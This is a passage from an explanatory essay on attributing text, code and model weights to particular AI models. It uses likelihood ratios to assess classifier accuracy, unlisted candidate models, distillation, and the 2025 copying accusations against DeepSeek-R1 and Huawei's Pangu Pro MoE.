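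To find out which features identify a model, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Another model, GPT-4o mini, did the rewriting.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Words also shuffled into random order | 88.9% |
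| Letters shuffled instead | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Much of the fingerprint lies in word choice, since it remains when word order is removed. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing changes many of the words, but the classifier could still identify the source of most paraphrased answers, so the models must also differ in the content of their answers. These results do not show that a classifier trained on original answers would do as well on paraphrased ones, which is the situation an investigator is more likely to face.

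Attribution is harder with simpler classifiers and more closely related models. Modarres and colleagues used a basic statistical classifier on models from eight families. It was right 81% of the time on the original answers. Accuracy fell to 56% after they had another model paraphrase the answers and then removed formatting, capitals, punctuation, and the opening and closing words. For pairs of Llama models, its accuracy was between 61% and 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues' stronger classifier reached only 59.8% on four sizes of the same Qwen model, compared with 25% for guessing.

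### The missing candidate

All these accuracy figures come from tests in which the true source was on the list. To test what happens when it isn't, Sun and colleagues added a sixth model, Microsoft's Phi-4, then left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and gave it the missing model's answers. With Grok left out, the classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It also assigned most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT when those models were left out.

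A classifier trained on text from both Grok and ChatGPT could tell them apart 97.7% of the time. But a classifier trained without Grok's text has not learned which features separate the two, and it usually attributed Grok's text to ChatGPT, the closest match among its five candidates.

The figures allow an illustrative calculation. Suppose ChatGPT and an unlisted model are equally common, and the classifier labels 97% of ChatGPT's texts and 83% of the unlisted model's texts as "ChatGPT". The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.83, or about 1.2. With even prior odds, the source probability is

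$$\frac{0.97}{0.97+0.83}\approx 54\%$$

The label hardly changes the probability from 50%. The calculation combines figures from two experiments. The 97% is the original classifier's accuracy over all five models, not its rate for ChatGPT alone, and the 83% comes from a different classifier that had Phi-4 on its list.

An unlisted model can make attributions less reliable even when it is rare. In the next table, the five listed models are equally common, and the classifier spreads its errors evenly among them, so it labels about 0.7% of the texts from each of the other four "ChatGPT". A sixth, unlisted model wrote the remaining texts, and the classifier labels 83% of them "ChatGPT".

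| Share of all texts by the unlisted model | Probability that ChatGPT wrote a text labelled "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 1% | 93% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 17% (as common as each listed model) | 53% |
| 50% | 19% |

In the first row, someone who reads the 3% error rate as a 3% chance that another model wrote the text gets the right answer, because the shares are equal. In the other rows, the same reading gives the wrong answer because the developer measured the error rate on a reference population that left out the model most easily confused with the one named. Correcting for base rates among the five listed models would not fix this.

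A developer can estimate the size of the problem for any classifier by repeating the leave-one-out experiment. The share of a removed model's texts that the classifier attributes to a given model is a match probability for a source it has never seen. This share will vary between removed models, and the highest value is a better warning than the average.

### New versions of listed models

A list can also become incomplete when a company updates its model. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each of five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They tested the classifiers on the three newer versions, counting an answer as correct if it named the right family. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%.

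If the mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong families, this fall in accuracy reduces the likelihood ratio of a label from about 900 to about 10. With a prior of 20%, the source probability then drops from 99.6% to 72%. An investigator who quotes the accuracy measured on old versions would therefore greatly overstate the evidence about a text from a new version.

Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, did better, with 84.3% accuracy on the new versions. It starts from an ordinary language model and trains a small add-on for each family, which makes the model better at predicting that family's text. To attribute a text, ATLAS checks which add-on best predicts each successive token and limits how much any single token can count. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% when the subject matter and prompting style changed as well as the version.

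### Inherited style

An unlisted model may resemble a listed one because it was trained on the listed model's outputs. Sun and colleagues trained two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models apart 96.5% of the time before this training but only 59.8% of the time afterwards, not far above guessing. They also trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, a model's style depended heavily on which model's outputs it was trained on.

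If a classifier's list includes a teacher model but not the student distilled from it, the classifier will tend to attribute the student's texts to the teacher. Ko and colleagues tested this with six public models whose developers had said which model each was distilled from. With only GPT, Claude and Gemini on the list, the classifier ATLAS attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to its teacher's family. It labelled most texts from two students of GPT as "GPT", even though one student was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

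They then ran the same three-name classifier on texts from seven widely used models made by Chinese companies. It assigned most of the texts from four of the models to a single family.

| Model that wrote the texts | Most common label | Share of texts with that label | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude | 93.8% | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT | 90.6% | 1.10 |
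| Kimi-K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% | 1.17 |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude | 84.7% | 1.18 |

The last column gives the strongest evidence the label could provide for the named family over the model in that row, assuming the classifier labels all of the named family's own texts correctly. Even then, if Claude and Kimi-K2.6 were equally likely to have written a text, a "Claude" label would raise the probability that Claude wrote it to only 54%. The illustrative figure from Sun and colleagues' older models was also 54%.

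When the goal is to identify which model wrote a text, a "Claude" label on Kimi's work is a false match, whatever its cause. It is a separate question whether the resemblance shows that one developer copied another. The detection company Copyleaks raised that question about DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Ko and colleagues do not assume that any of the seven models learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same public text. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to recognise which of several large collections of web pages a passage came from. Given a language model's outputs, the classifier could also identify which collection the model had learned from. If two developers use the same collection, their models' outputs may share features that come from it. And since many web pages now contain AI-written text, a developer's model could pick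 up some of ChatGPT's style from them without the developer querying ChatGPT.

The label does not show which model influenced the other, either. When Sun and colleagues removed ChatGPT from the list of candidates, the classifier assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. GPT-4o, which wrote those answers, came out months before Phi-4, so it could not have learned its style from Phi-4.

Including both the student and the teacher in the list of candidates can remove much of the confusion. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers on three teacher–student pairs, and accuracy ranged from 75% for a Llama pair to 99.6% for a Mistral pair. But the investigator has to know that the student exists and collect samples from it.

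### Attributing code

Classifiers for code depend on their lists of candidate models in the same way. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) built LLM-AuthorBench, a benchmark of 32,000 compilable C programs that eight models wrote for 4,000 tasks. Their best classifier told GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's with 97.56% accuracy and chose among five models with 95.40% accuracy.

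Comments, the notes in code meant for human readers, were the strongest clue. In the five-model test, a classifier based on the language model BERT scored 92.65% with comments and 85.45% without them. GPT-4o tended to explain even a very simple program line by line, while GPT-4.1 did not. Anyone can delete comments or ask for a different style, and the study did not test deliberately disguised programs.

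Later work has used other lists of candidates. *GoCoMA* (2026) evaluates its method on two benchmarks, LLM-AuthorBench and the larger CoDET-M4, which has nearly 500,000 samples, about half of them written by people.

| Test | Programming languages | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues' five-model test | C | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 |
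| LLM-AuthorBench, all models | C | The same five, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B |
| CoDET-M4 | C++, Java, Python | Human programmers, CodeLlama-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, CodeQwen1.5-7B, Nxcode-orpo-7B, GPT-4o |

*Code Fingerprints* (2026) covers four models and four programming languages. It tries to separate the features of a program that are due to the model from those due to the task, and reports reliable attribution among the four models.

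None of the lists in the table contains a model released in 2026. If a security firm used one of these classifiers on new malware, the classifier would often have to choose among models the attacker did not use. The five-model classifier would misname every program by GPT-4o, which is in the same benchmark but is not one of the five. Bisztray and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a closed group of models, and leave unseen models to future work.

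Their results still allow a rough calculation. The five-model classifier correctly labelled 723 of 800 DeepSeek programs, or 90%. Suppose an unlisted model is as common as DeepSeek in a collection of malware, and the classifier labels half of the unlisted model's programs "DeepSeek", which is an assumed figure. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and the probability that a program labelled "DeepSeek" came from DeepSeek rather than the unlisted model is 64%. If the classifier mislabels only 5% of the unlisted model's programs this way, the probability is 95%. The classifier's published accuracy would be the same in both cases.

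*AICD Bench* (2026) argues that naming individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and tests whether a classifier can name the model's family instead. This shortens the list of candidates and avoids some confusion between closely related models. It does not help when a program comes from a family that is not on the list, and Ko and colleagues' results on prose suggest that new versions within a listed family can still cause errors.

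### Classifiers that can answer "none of these"

An open-set classifier can decline to name any model on its list. The simplest kind answers "unknown" when its highest probability is below a threshold, say 90%. A higher threshold rejects more texts from unlisted models, but also more from listed ones. The method works only if the highest probability is generally lower for texts from models that weren't in the training data.

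*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on books by ten recent models, averaging 49,000 words. The study held out one model at a time and scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers. With plenty of training data, six methods scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on books by the listed models, but between 0.28 and 0.58 on books by unseen models.

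A version of TRACE, the paper's own method, did best on unseen models. TRACE measures how predictable each successive token is to a small language model. Two versions of it also correctly classified every book by ten human authors as coming from outside the list. Human writing was therefore much easier for them to reject than text from an unfamiliar model. Several of the other methods tended to attribute an unseen model's text to a listed model from the same family.

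*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on books by five models in six languages. With enough training data, the strongest methods kept high scores on unseen models. A simple method based on short sequences of words and characters did best on unseen models in five of the six languages. In Shetty and colleagues' test, a similar method had scored only 0.28 on unseen models, and its results varied widely between random splits of the data. A method's success at rejecting one set of unseen models may therefore be a poor predictor of its success with another.

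The better results also call for caution because Greco and colleagues highlight the best method for each language and condition, while an investigator would have to choose a method without knowing which will do best. The books also averaged about 59,000 words, far more than a student essay or a chatbot's answer. More training data did not always help. One neural network became worse at rejecting unseen models in Italian, Chinese and English when it had more training books, possibly because it became overconfident.

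Ko and colleagues' method can reject a text without a confidence threshold. It returns "none" if no add-on predicts the text better than the original language model does. This worked fairly well for Falcon3 and Granite, which have no reported link to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The program rejected 68% of Falcon3's texts and 75% of Granite's. But the texts from the seven widely used models, including Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, resembled those of a listed family more closely, and the program rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from any of these models.

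Image generators show a similar pattern. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a classifier on 17 generators and tested it on 10 others, repeating this with five random divisions of the 27. The classifier scored 0.896 overall at separating known from unknown generators, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Modified versions of a listed generator were the hardest to reject. The classifier also failed to reject most images from Midjourney 6 when Midjourney 7 was listed, and most images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2.

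In the illustrative ChatGPT example, a "none" option would have to reject most of the unlisted model's texts to make the ChatGPT label convincing. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of ChatGPT's texts. It would then have to reject about 94% of the unlisted model's texts to raise the probability that ChatGPT was the source from 54% to 95%. Rejecting half of them would raise it to only 69%.

Another approach is to add an "unknown" class to the classifier and train it on texts from models outside the main list. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, did this with analyses of political statements, using Qwen and Llama as the unknown models. The F1 score for this class was 0.951 on new statements. However, the training data appear to include texts from the same two models, so the classifier may have learned to recognise Qwen and Llama rather than unfamiliar models in general.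 The score therefore does not show how the classifier would treat a model that is new to it.

An investigator who suspects one particular model doesn't need a list of candidates. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool called Anubis that tests whether most of the programs in a set came from a single named model. It computes how probable each program is under that model and looks at the pattern across the whole set. With about 2,000 samples, it scored at least 0.9 at separating the right model from others, on the same scale as for the image classifier. A test that needs so many samples might suit a dispute over a company's entire code base, but not a single piece of malware. The investigator also needs access to the suspected model's probabilities. Even without a list, the false-positive rate depends on which other models the developers tested the tool on.

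### When the list really is closed

Sometimes the investigator knows every possible source. Suppose the organisers of a writing contest for five AI models receive the texts directly from the models, so no other model could have written an entry, and then lose the record of which model wrote which. If each model wrote the same number of entries and the classifier is as accurate as Sun and colleagues', each attribution has about a 97% chance of being right.

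If the models submitted unequal numbers of entries, the organisers can correct for the base rates because they know how many came from each model. If ChatGPT wrote only 1 of 100 entries, an entry labelled "ChatGPT" would have a 57% chance of being ChatGPT's, given the 0.7% error rate from the earlier table.

Dietrich's study has a real example of a closed list. In its software, models from four companies analyse political statements, and the operator hides their names so that they will not favour one another. The list is closed because the operator chose the models and knows that no others took part. Hiding the names was not enough to hide the models' identities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right source for 99.6% of 900 analyses when given 40 labelled examples, and was right 70.4% of the time without examples.

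Other evidence can narrow an open list of candidates. If a company's computers can reach only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and a programmer admits using one of those computers to have a model write a C program, the classifier that separates those two models can help identify which one wrote it. If the programmer could have used a phone instead, other models are candidates again.

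## Accusations of copying: DeepSeek-R1 and Pangu Pro MoE

When a test attributes many of one company's texts to a rival's model, people may conclude that the company copied the rival. The question is then how a developer built a model, and it needs a likelihood ratio of its own:

$$\frac{P(\text{resemblance}\mid\text{copied})}{P(\text{resemblance}\mid\text{did not copy})}$$

Researchers can estimate the top of this fraction by testing models whose developers have said which model they started from or learned from. To estimate the bottom, they need models that were certainly made without copying, which are harder to find because many developers do not publish their training data. In 2025, accusers reported strong resemblances in two cases but had little evidence about how often such a resemblance arises without copying. One accusation concerned the writing style of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek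 released in January, and the other concerned the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei released in June.

### Three classifiers and 13,000 prompts

Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, describe a test they developed at the detection company Copyleaks. They trained three classifiers of different designs on English texts from four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. Each classifier had to assign every text to one of the four. The researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on it, and recorded "no agreement" otherwise. The classifiers failed to agree on only 1.06% of 200,000 new texts from the same four families.

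The researchers then gave 13,000 prompts to each of four models from outside those families.

| Model that wrote the texts | All three said "OpenAI" | All three said "Llama" | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | 0.1% at most | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 8.8% | 65% |
| phi-4 | 0.7% at most | 0.7% at most | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 74.2% is the share of R1's texts that were labelled "OpenAI", about 9,600 of the 13,000. As a conditional probability, it is P(labelled "OpenAI" | DeepSeek-R1 wrote the text). It is neither the probability that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs nor the share of R1's training data that came from OpenAI. With a million prompts, Copyleaks could have measured the percentage more precisely, but it would have learned no more about why R1 writes as it does.

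All 9,600 labels are wrong about which model wrote the texts. The classifiers unanimously labelled 98.6% of OpenAI's texts "OpenAI", compared with 74.2% of R1's, so the label favours OpenAI over R1 by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 (98.6/74.2).

### The 0.04% false-positive rate

Bitton and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.04% for the unanimous test. They measured it on the 200,000 texts from the four known families, so it covers mistakes such as labelling a Gemini text "Claude". On R1's texts, the rate of false "OpenAI" labels was more than 1,800 times as high. Quoting 0.04% as the chance that R1's resemblance to OpenAI is a false alarm is wrong for two reasons. The figure comes from the wrong reference population, and even a figure from the right one would be a match probability, not the probability that a match is a false alarm.

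The three classifiers had separate false-positive rates of 0.52%, 0.22% and 0.78%. If their errors were independent, the chance that all three would make the same mistake would be no higher than the product of these rates:

$$0.0052\times0.0022\times0.0078\approx 0.00000009$$

If the classifiers' errors were independent, the rate of unanimous false labels would be about 9 in 100 million. The measured rate is 0.04%, about 4,500 times as high. For the "OpenAI" label alone, independent errors would have produced about 0.04 unanimous false labels on the 150,000 texts from the other three families, but the classifiers produced 78. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors are correlated.

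Requiring all three classifiers to agree did help, since the best single classifier had a false-positive rate more than five times as high. But it protects an unlisted model only if the classifiers make different mistakes about that model. Bitton and colleagues expected different mistakes, but the classifiers made the same one on most of R1's texts.

### phi-4 learned from OpenAI's models

Microsoft's phi-4 is a less clear contrast than it seems. The three classifiers hardly ever agreed about its texts, but that does not mean the texts resembled none of the four families. If each classifier had picked one of the four labels at random, all three would have agreed on about 6% of texts. They agreed on 0.7% of phi-4's texts and on none of Grok-1's, so they must have disagreed systematically. For example, one classifier might have labelled nearly everything "Llama" while the other two labelled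 it "OpenAI". Bitton and colleagues do not report each classifier's labels, but their published figures are consistent with two of the three having labelled every phi-4 text "OpenAI".

Microsoft also trained phi-4 partly on OpenAI's outputs. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) calls GPT-4o the model's "teacher". Late in training, Microsoft collected answers from GPT-4o, another GPT-4 model and phi-4 itself, and arranged them in about 850,000 pairs. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was better, and Microsoft trained phi-4 to favour that one.

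So at least one model learned from OpenAI's outputs without producing a match. This kind of training may leave little trace in a model's style, or these particular classifiers may have missed the trace. Sun and colleagues' classifier assigned most of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4 when ChatGPT was not on its list, which suggests that the two models do write alike.

Another reason Grok-1 is a poor comparison is that its developer, xAI, released it as a base model, without the further training that teaches a model to answer like a chatbot. A base model may differ in style from all four families of chatbots whether or not its developer copied anything.

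### How strong was the evidence against DeepSeek?

With phi-4 set aside, only Mixtral and Grok-1 remain as examples of models that did not learn from OpenAI's outputs, and even that is an assumption. Both matched far less often than R1, but two comparisons cannot rule out a match probability as high as 78%. If 78% of all models built without OpenAI's outputs matched as strongly as R1 did, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.22 × 0.22) that neither of two such models would.

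Even if copying always produced a match, the likelihood ratio could then be as low as 1/0.78, or about 1.3. The Copyleaks results are also compatible with a much higher ratio, such as 20. Someone who began with a 30% suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs should raise it to about 36% if the ratio is 1.3, and to about 90% if it is 20.

Ko and colleagues' later work helps estimate the top of the fraction. For six openly distilled models, their classifier attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the teacher's family, so a share of 74% is about what one would expect from a distilled model. To estimate the bottom, they too had only two models with no reported link to the families on their list.

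R1 could also have acquired the style of OpenAI's models indirectly, from web pages or public datasets that contain their output. Copyleaks took some of its prompts from one such public dataset, alpaca-gpt4, which also includes GPT-4's answers. OpenAI could look for direct evidence in its own account records, but it declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence against DeepSeek.

### From "similar" to "yes"

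Bitton and colleagues write cautiously in the paper that the result suggests "strong stylistic similarity" and raises questions about its causes. Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek's AI a brand-new secondhand ChatGPT?* quotes Shai Nisan of Copyleaks as saying that the similarity "doesn't definitively prove or declare DeepSeek as a derivative" and calling for further investigation.

Some press coverage went much further. Digital Journal's *Has DeepSeek’s OpenAI copying been exposed?* asked whether R1 had trained on OpenAI's model and answered "yes". It called the similarity clear copying and said phi-4's result confirmed independent training. TechEconomy also took that result as a sign of independent training. Tech.co's *Study* concluded that the research backed claims of foul play by DeepSeek.

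These articles treat a match as a sign of copying and no match as a sign of independence. That rule gives the wrong answer for phi-4, the only one of the four models for which a technical report names an OpenAI model as the teacher. Microsoft published that report in December 2024, about three months before the Copyleaks study.

Copyleaks was also less careful in its publicity than in its paper. Tech.co quotes the company as saying that its method, with a 0.04% false-positive rate, accurately identified texts from "both known and unknown AI models", but that rate covers only known models.

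### The closest model depends on the measure

In a study from the same weeks, *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's answers matched those of Gemini and Claude most often. They gave several models the same classification tasks, such as deciding whether a person or an AI had written the abstract of a statistics paper, and compared the models' answers rather than their writing style.

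DeepSeek-R1 and Claude agreed on 64% of the abstracts in one version of this task and 70% in the other. GPT-4o-mini (the OpenAI model in the comparison), Gemini and Llama answered "human" nearly every time, so they agreed with one another almost completely. In a second task, the models judged how important a citation was to the paper that contained it. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, was used for this task and agreed with Gemini 83% of the time.

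This is hardly evidence against the claim that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. A model could pick up ChatGPT's phrasing without judging citations the way GPT-4o-mini does, so the result is about as likely whether or not DeepSeek copied. But an accuser with only this measure could have accused DeepSeek of copying Google or Anthropic. Anyone who tries several measures and reports only the most incriminating one raises the match probability, just as a teacher does by running one detector after another.

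### Attention patterns in Pangu Pro MoE

Pangu Pro MoE is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many smaller networks and uses only some of them for each token. Huawei released its weights on June 30, 2025. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, an ordinary "dense" model by Alibaba. The alleged method, called upcycling, starts with the weights of a trained dense model, expands them into a mixture of experts and continues training.

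Unlike distillation, upcycling requires the original model's weights. Because the weights of both models are public, HonestAGI could compare them directly.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's method. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with an attention mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. The mechanism's weights form four matrices called query, key, value and output. For each matrix in each layer, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its numbers, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave them four sequences per model, with one value per layer.

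They rescaled each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the pattern of rises and falls from layer to layer mattered. If two models had different numbers of layers, they stretched the shorter sequence to fit. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' sequences, which is 1 if the patterns have exactly the same shape and about 0 if they are unrelated. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B, the results were:

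| Matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

To use a correlation of 0.927 as evidence of copying, one has to know how often models that share a base reach it and how often unrelated models do. The figure does not mean that Huawei took 92.7% of the weights from Qwen, or that there is a 92.7% chance that it took any.

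Yoon and colleagues have good evidence on the first point, from tests on several models with published origins. The curves for NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B were virtually identical to those for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which NVIDIA had trained further to make it. Two models that others had built from Qwen2.5-7B also kept its pattern. The closest parallel was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba had upcycled from a dense model of its own, and the similarity there was also strong. These cases show that the test can identify derived models, but they don't show how often it would flag independent ones. The RoBERTa detector caught nearly every AI text, but it also flagged 95% of the human ones.

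### How rare is 0.927?

HonestAGI's evidence on the match probability came from comparing twelve models with one another. Most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, while those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B was higher than the rest. HonestAGI also found similar patterns in the models' feed-forward networks. It wrote that the probability of such patterns arising independently was "extremely low", but did not measure it.

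Twelve models form 66 pairs, which leaves 65 besides the one in dispute. If none of 65 independent pairs reaches 0.927, the true rate among unrelated pairs could still be about 4.5%, since that rate would produce no such pair 5% of the time. But the 65 pairs are far from independent, because each model appears in many of them. The ten models other than Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B form only five pairs with no model in common. If none of those five reaches 0.927, the true rate could still be about 45% by the same calculation.

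A standard significance test for correlations does not solve the problem. Yoon and colleagues say they calculated p-values, but the usual p-value for a correlation assumes that unrelated sequences have no correlation on average. Their own comparison contradicts this, since most pairs of models have correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. For two models with 40 layers, an unremarkable correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.001, so nearly every pair would count as "significantly" similar.

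The choice of reference population matters here as much as it did for Troy Brown's brothers. Some pairs of Qwen models reached a correlation of 0.9, close to Pangu's 0.927, perhaps because Alibaba used similar designs and training methods for them. If Huawei had trained its own model from scratch but closely followed Alibaba's methods, the correlations within the Qwen family would be a better guide to the match probability than the 0.3 to 0.7 found for most pairs.

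### Huawei's reply and later tests

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*) and was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged that some basic components used open-source code from other language models, with the required copyright notices (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*).

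That admission concerns the program that builds and runs the model, not the weights that training produces. Two companies can run the same code and end up with unrelated weights. Shared code could still make the layers' patterns somewhat more alike, for instance by setting the initial weights in the same way, so it might innocently explain part of the correlation. HonestAGI did not test how much of the correlation shared code explains.

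Later studies of the method support it more strongly than the original twelve models did. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports the method's results on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting derived models. At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, the method caught 99.2% of derived pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 99.

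*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on pairs of models with known relationships. HonestAGI's method correctly gave high scores to pairs built from the same base. It was much less reliable at distinguishing pairs of different-sized models in the same series from pairs by unrelated developers, because their scores overlapped. This limits its use for tracing how models are related, but matters less for the charge against Huawei, which is that the two models share a base.

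Other measures may be less trustworthy. *FNF* (2026) found that a common one, called CKA, gave high similarity scores even to clearly unrelated models.

The next table shows how much the match probability affects the case against Huawei. The first two rows use the limits from HonestAGI's comparison and assume that a derived model would certainly match. The last row uses the LeaFBench result.

| Match probability | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a shared base, prior 10% | Probability of a shared base, prior 50% |
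|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (five separate pairs) | 2.2 | 20% | 69% |
| 4.5% (65 pairs treated as independent) | 22 | 71% | 96% |
| 1% (LeaFBench) | 99 | 92% | 99% |

The match probabilities in the first two rows are the highest the data allow, so the evidence may be stronger than those rows suggest. The last row applies only if a correlation of 0.927 is above the benchmark's threshold and the benchmark's unrelated pairs are a fair comparison for Pangu and Qwen. Chen and colleagues use a threshold of 0.92 for HonestAGI's method, but they apply it to a rescaled score, so Pangu's 0.927 does not necessarily pass it.

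HonestAGI searched eleven other models for a match with Pangu, and the accusation concerns the one that matched best. If each unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of eleven would match is up to 11%. As with the DNA database, this larger figure has to be combined with the prior probability of the broader claim that Huawei started from any of the eleven.

On this evidence, the accusation against Huawei is plausible. It is better supported than the one against DeepSeek because later researchers tested the method on many models of known origin. But HonestAGI presented the accusation as nearly certain, which a correlation without a measured match probability could not justify.

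### A p-value for shared weights

A better test would calculate the match probability from a known source of randomness, as a watermark test does. Developers normally set a model's weights to random numbers before training, so two developers who start from scratch draw different numbers. Zhang and Goldstein's test, MDIR, checks for traces of shared initial weights.

The test compares the two models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens in their vocabularies. For the tokens that both models share, it calculates the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If one model comes from the other, hardly any rotation is needed, apart perhaps from a reordering of the coordinates. If the two models started from separate random numbers, the best rotation should be random.

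The test therefore measures how close the rotation is to a pure reordering. Its score, c, can be as high as n, the number of coordinates in each token's list. The null hypothesis is that the models' weights are unrelated and the rotation is uniformly random. Under that hypothesis, the p-value is at most about

$$p\approx n!\;e^{-c^2/2}$$

The second factor is roughly the chance that a random rotation scores at least c for one reordering. Since the program searches all n! reorderings for the best one, the formula multiplies this chance by n!, just as the National Research Council's committee multiplied a DNA match probability by the number of profiles searched.

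Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a small Qwen model with 896 coordinates. They threw away its embeddings, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it further, so the new model was certainly a derivative. After about 12 billion tokens of training, the score was 325.9, and the p-value was around 10^−20,806 even after correcting for the roughly 10^2,258 possible reorderings. After 1.64 billion tokens, the score had been only 94.5, which was not significant, although the model was already a derivative. A high p-value therefore does not show that a developer worked independently.

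To check that the test detects shared weights rather than shared training data, they trained four small models, using two random starting points and two collections of text. The test linked the models with the same starting point and found no significant link between models that shared only training data. HonestAGI reported no such check for its 0.927 figure, and Copyleaks' 74.2% figure cannot distinguish a shared source of training data from direct copying.

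The test also works on upcycled models. It gave a p-value of about 10^−361,049 for the Alibaba pair that HonestAGI had used as a parallel. It showed no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which Moonshot developed independently. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in another comparison of 25 models, but they list it under "models of unclear origin", and their main text gives no p-value for its pairing with Qwen-2.5 14B.

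Two other tests from 2025 use different kinds of randomness. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu and colleagues, relies on the fact that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. If two models are independent, shuffling one model's units should not systematically make the models less alike, so the test compares their actual similarity with their similarity after many shuffles. Palimpsestic membership inference, by Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses the order of a model's training examples. Models tend to memorise recent examples better. If the developer shuffled the examples at random, an unrelated model should not systematically favour the later ones, but a derivative may. This test does not require the suspect model's weights.

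### What a tiny p-value leaves open

A p-value of 10^−20,806 is still a match probability, but transposing it does no practical harm, because no reasonable prior probability of copying is low enough to make chance a serious explanation. The remaining doubts concern causes that the null hypothesis leaves out. If one comparison in 10,000 goes wrong because someone mislabelled a file of weights, the match probability is about 1 in 10,000, whatever the formula gives. The formula also depends on an idealised account of training, although the test made no errors on LeaFBench.

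Once chance and error have been ruled out, a shared origin can have several explanations. Model A may come from B, B may come from A, or both may come from a third model. Zhang and Goldstein say that their test cannot yet determine such relationships. Release dates can help, since Alibaba published Qwen-2.5 14B before Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, but they do not rule out a common ancestor. Two models that started from the same random weights would also count as related, even if neither developer had used the other's trained weights.

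A p-value also does not show that the reuse was wrong. A licence may allow a company to build on another's weights, and many of the derived models in these studies are openly documented. HonestAGI also accused Huawei of describing a derived model as one trained from scratch. Establishing that would require comparing the evidence about the weights with what Huawei had said about the model's training.

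A test of shared weights is unsuited to the accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. A student model that starts from its own random weights and learns only from a teacher's outputs shares no weights with the teacher, so Zhang and Goldstein's test should find nothing, however much the student learned. A small p-value would support a different accusation, that DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's weights.

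## From the model to the developer or user responsible

Investigators who correctly identify the model that wrote a piece of malware still need other evidence to identify who asked for it. Forensic scientists have long dealt with the same problem, because knowing where a trace came from does not establish what a suspect did.

### Source, activity and offence

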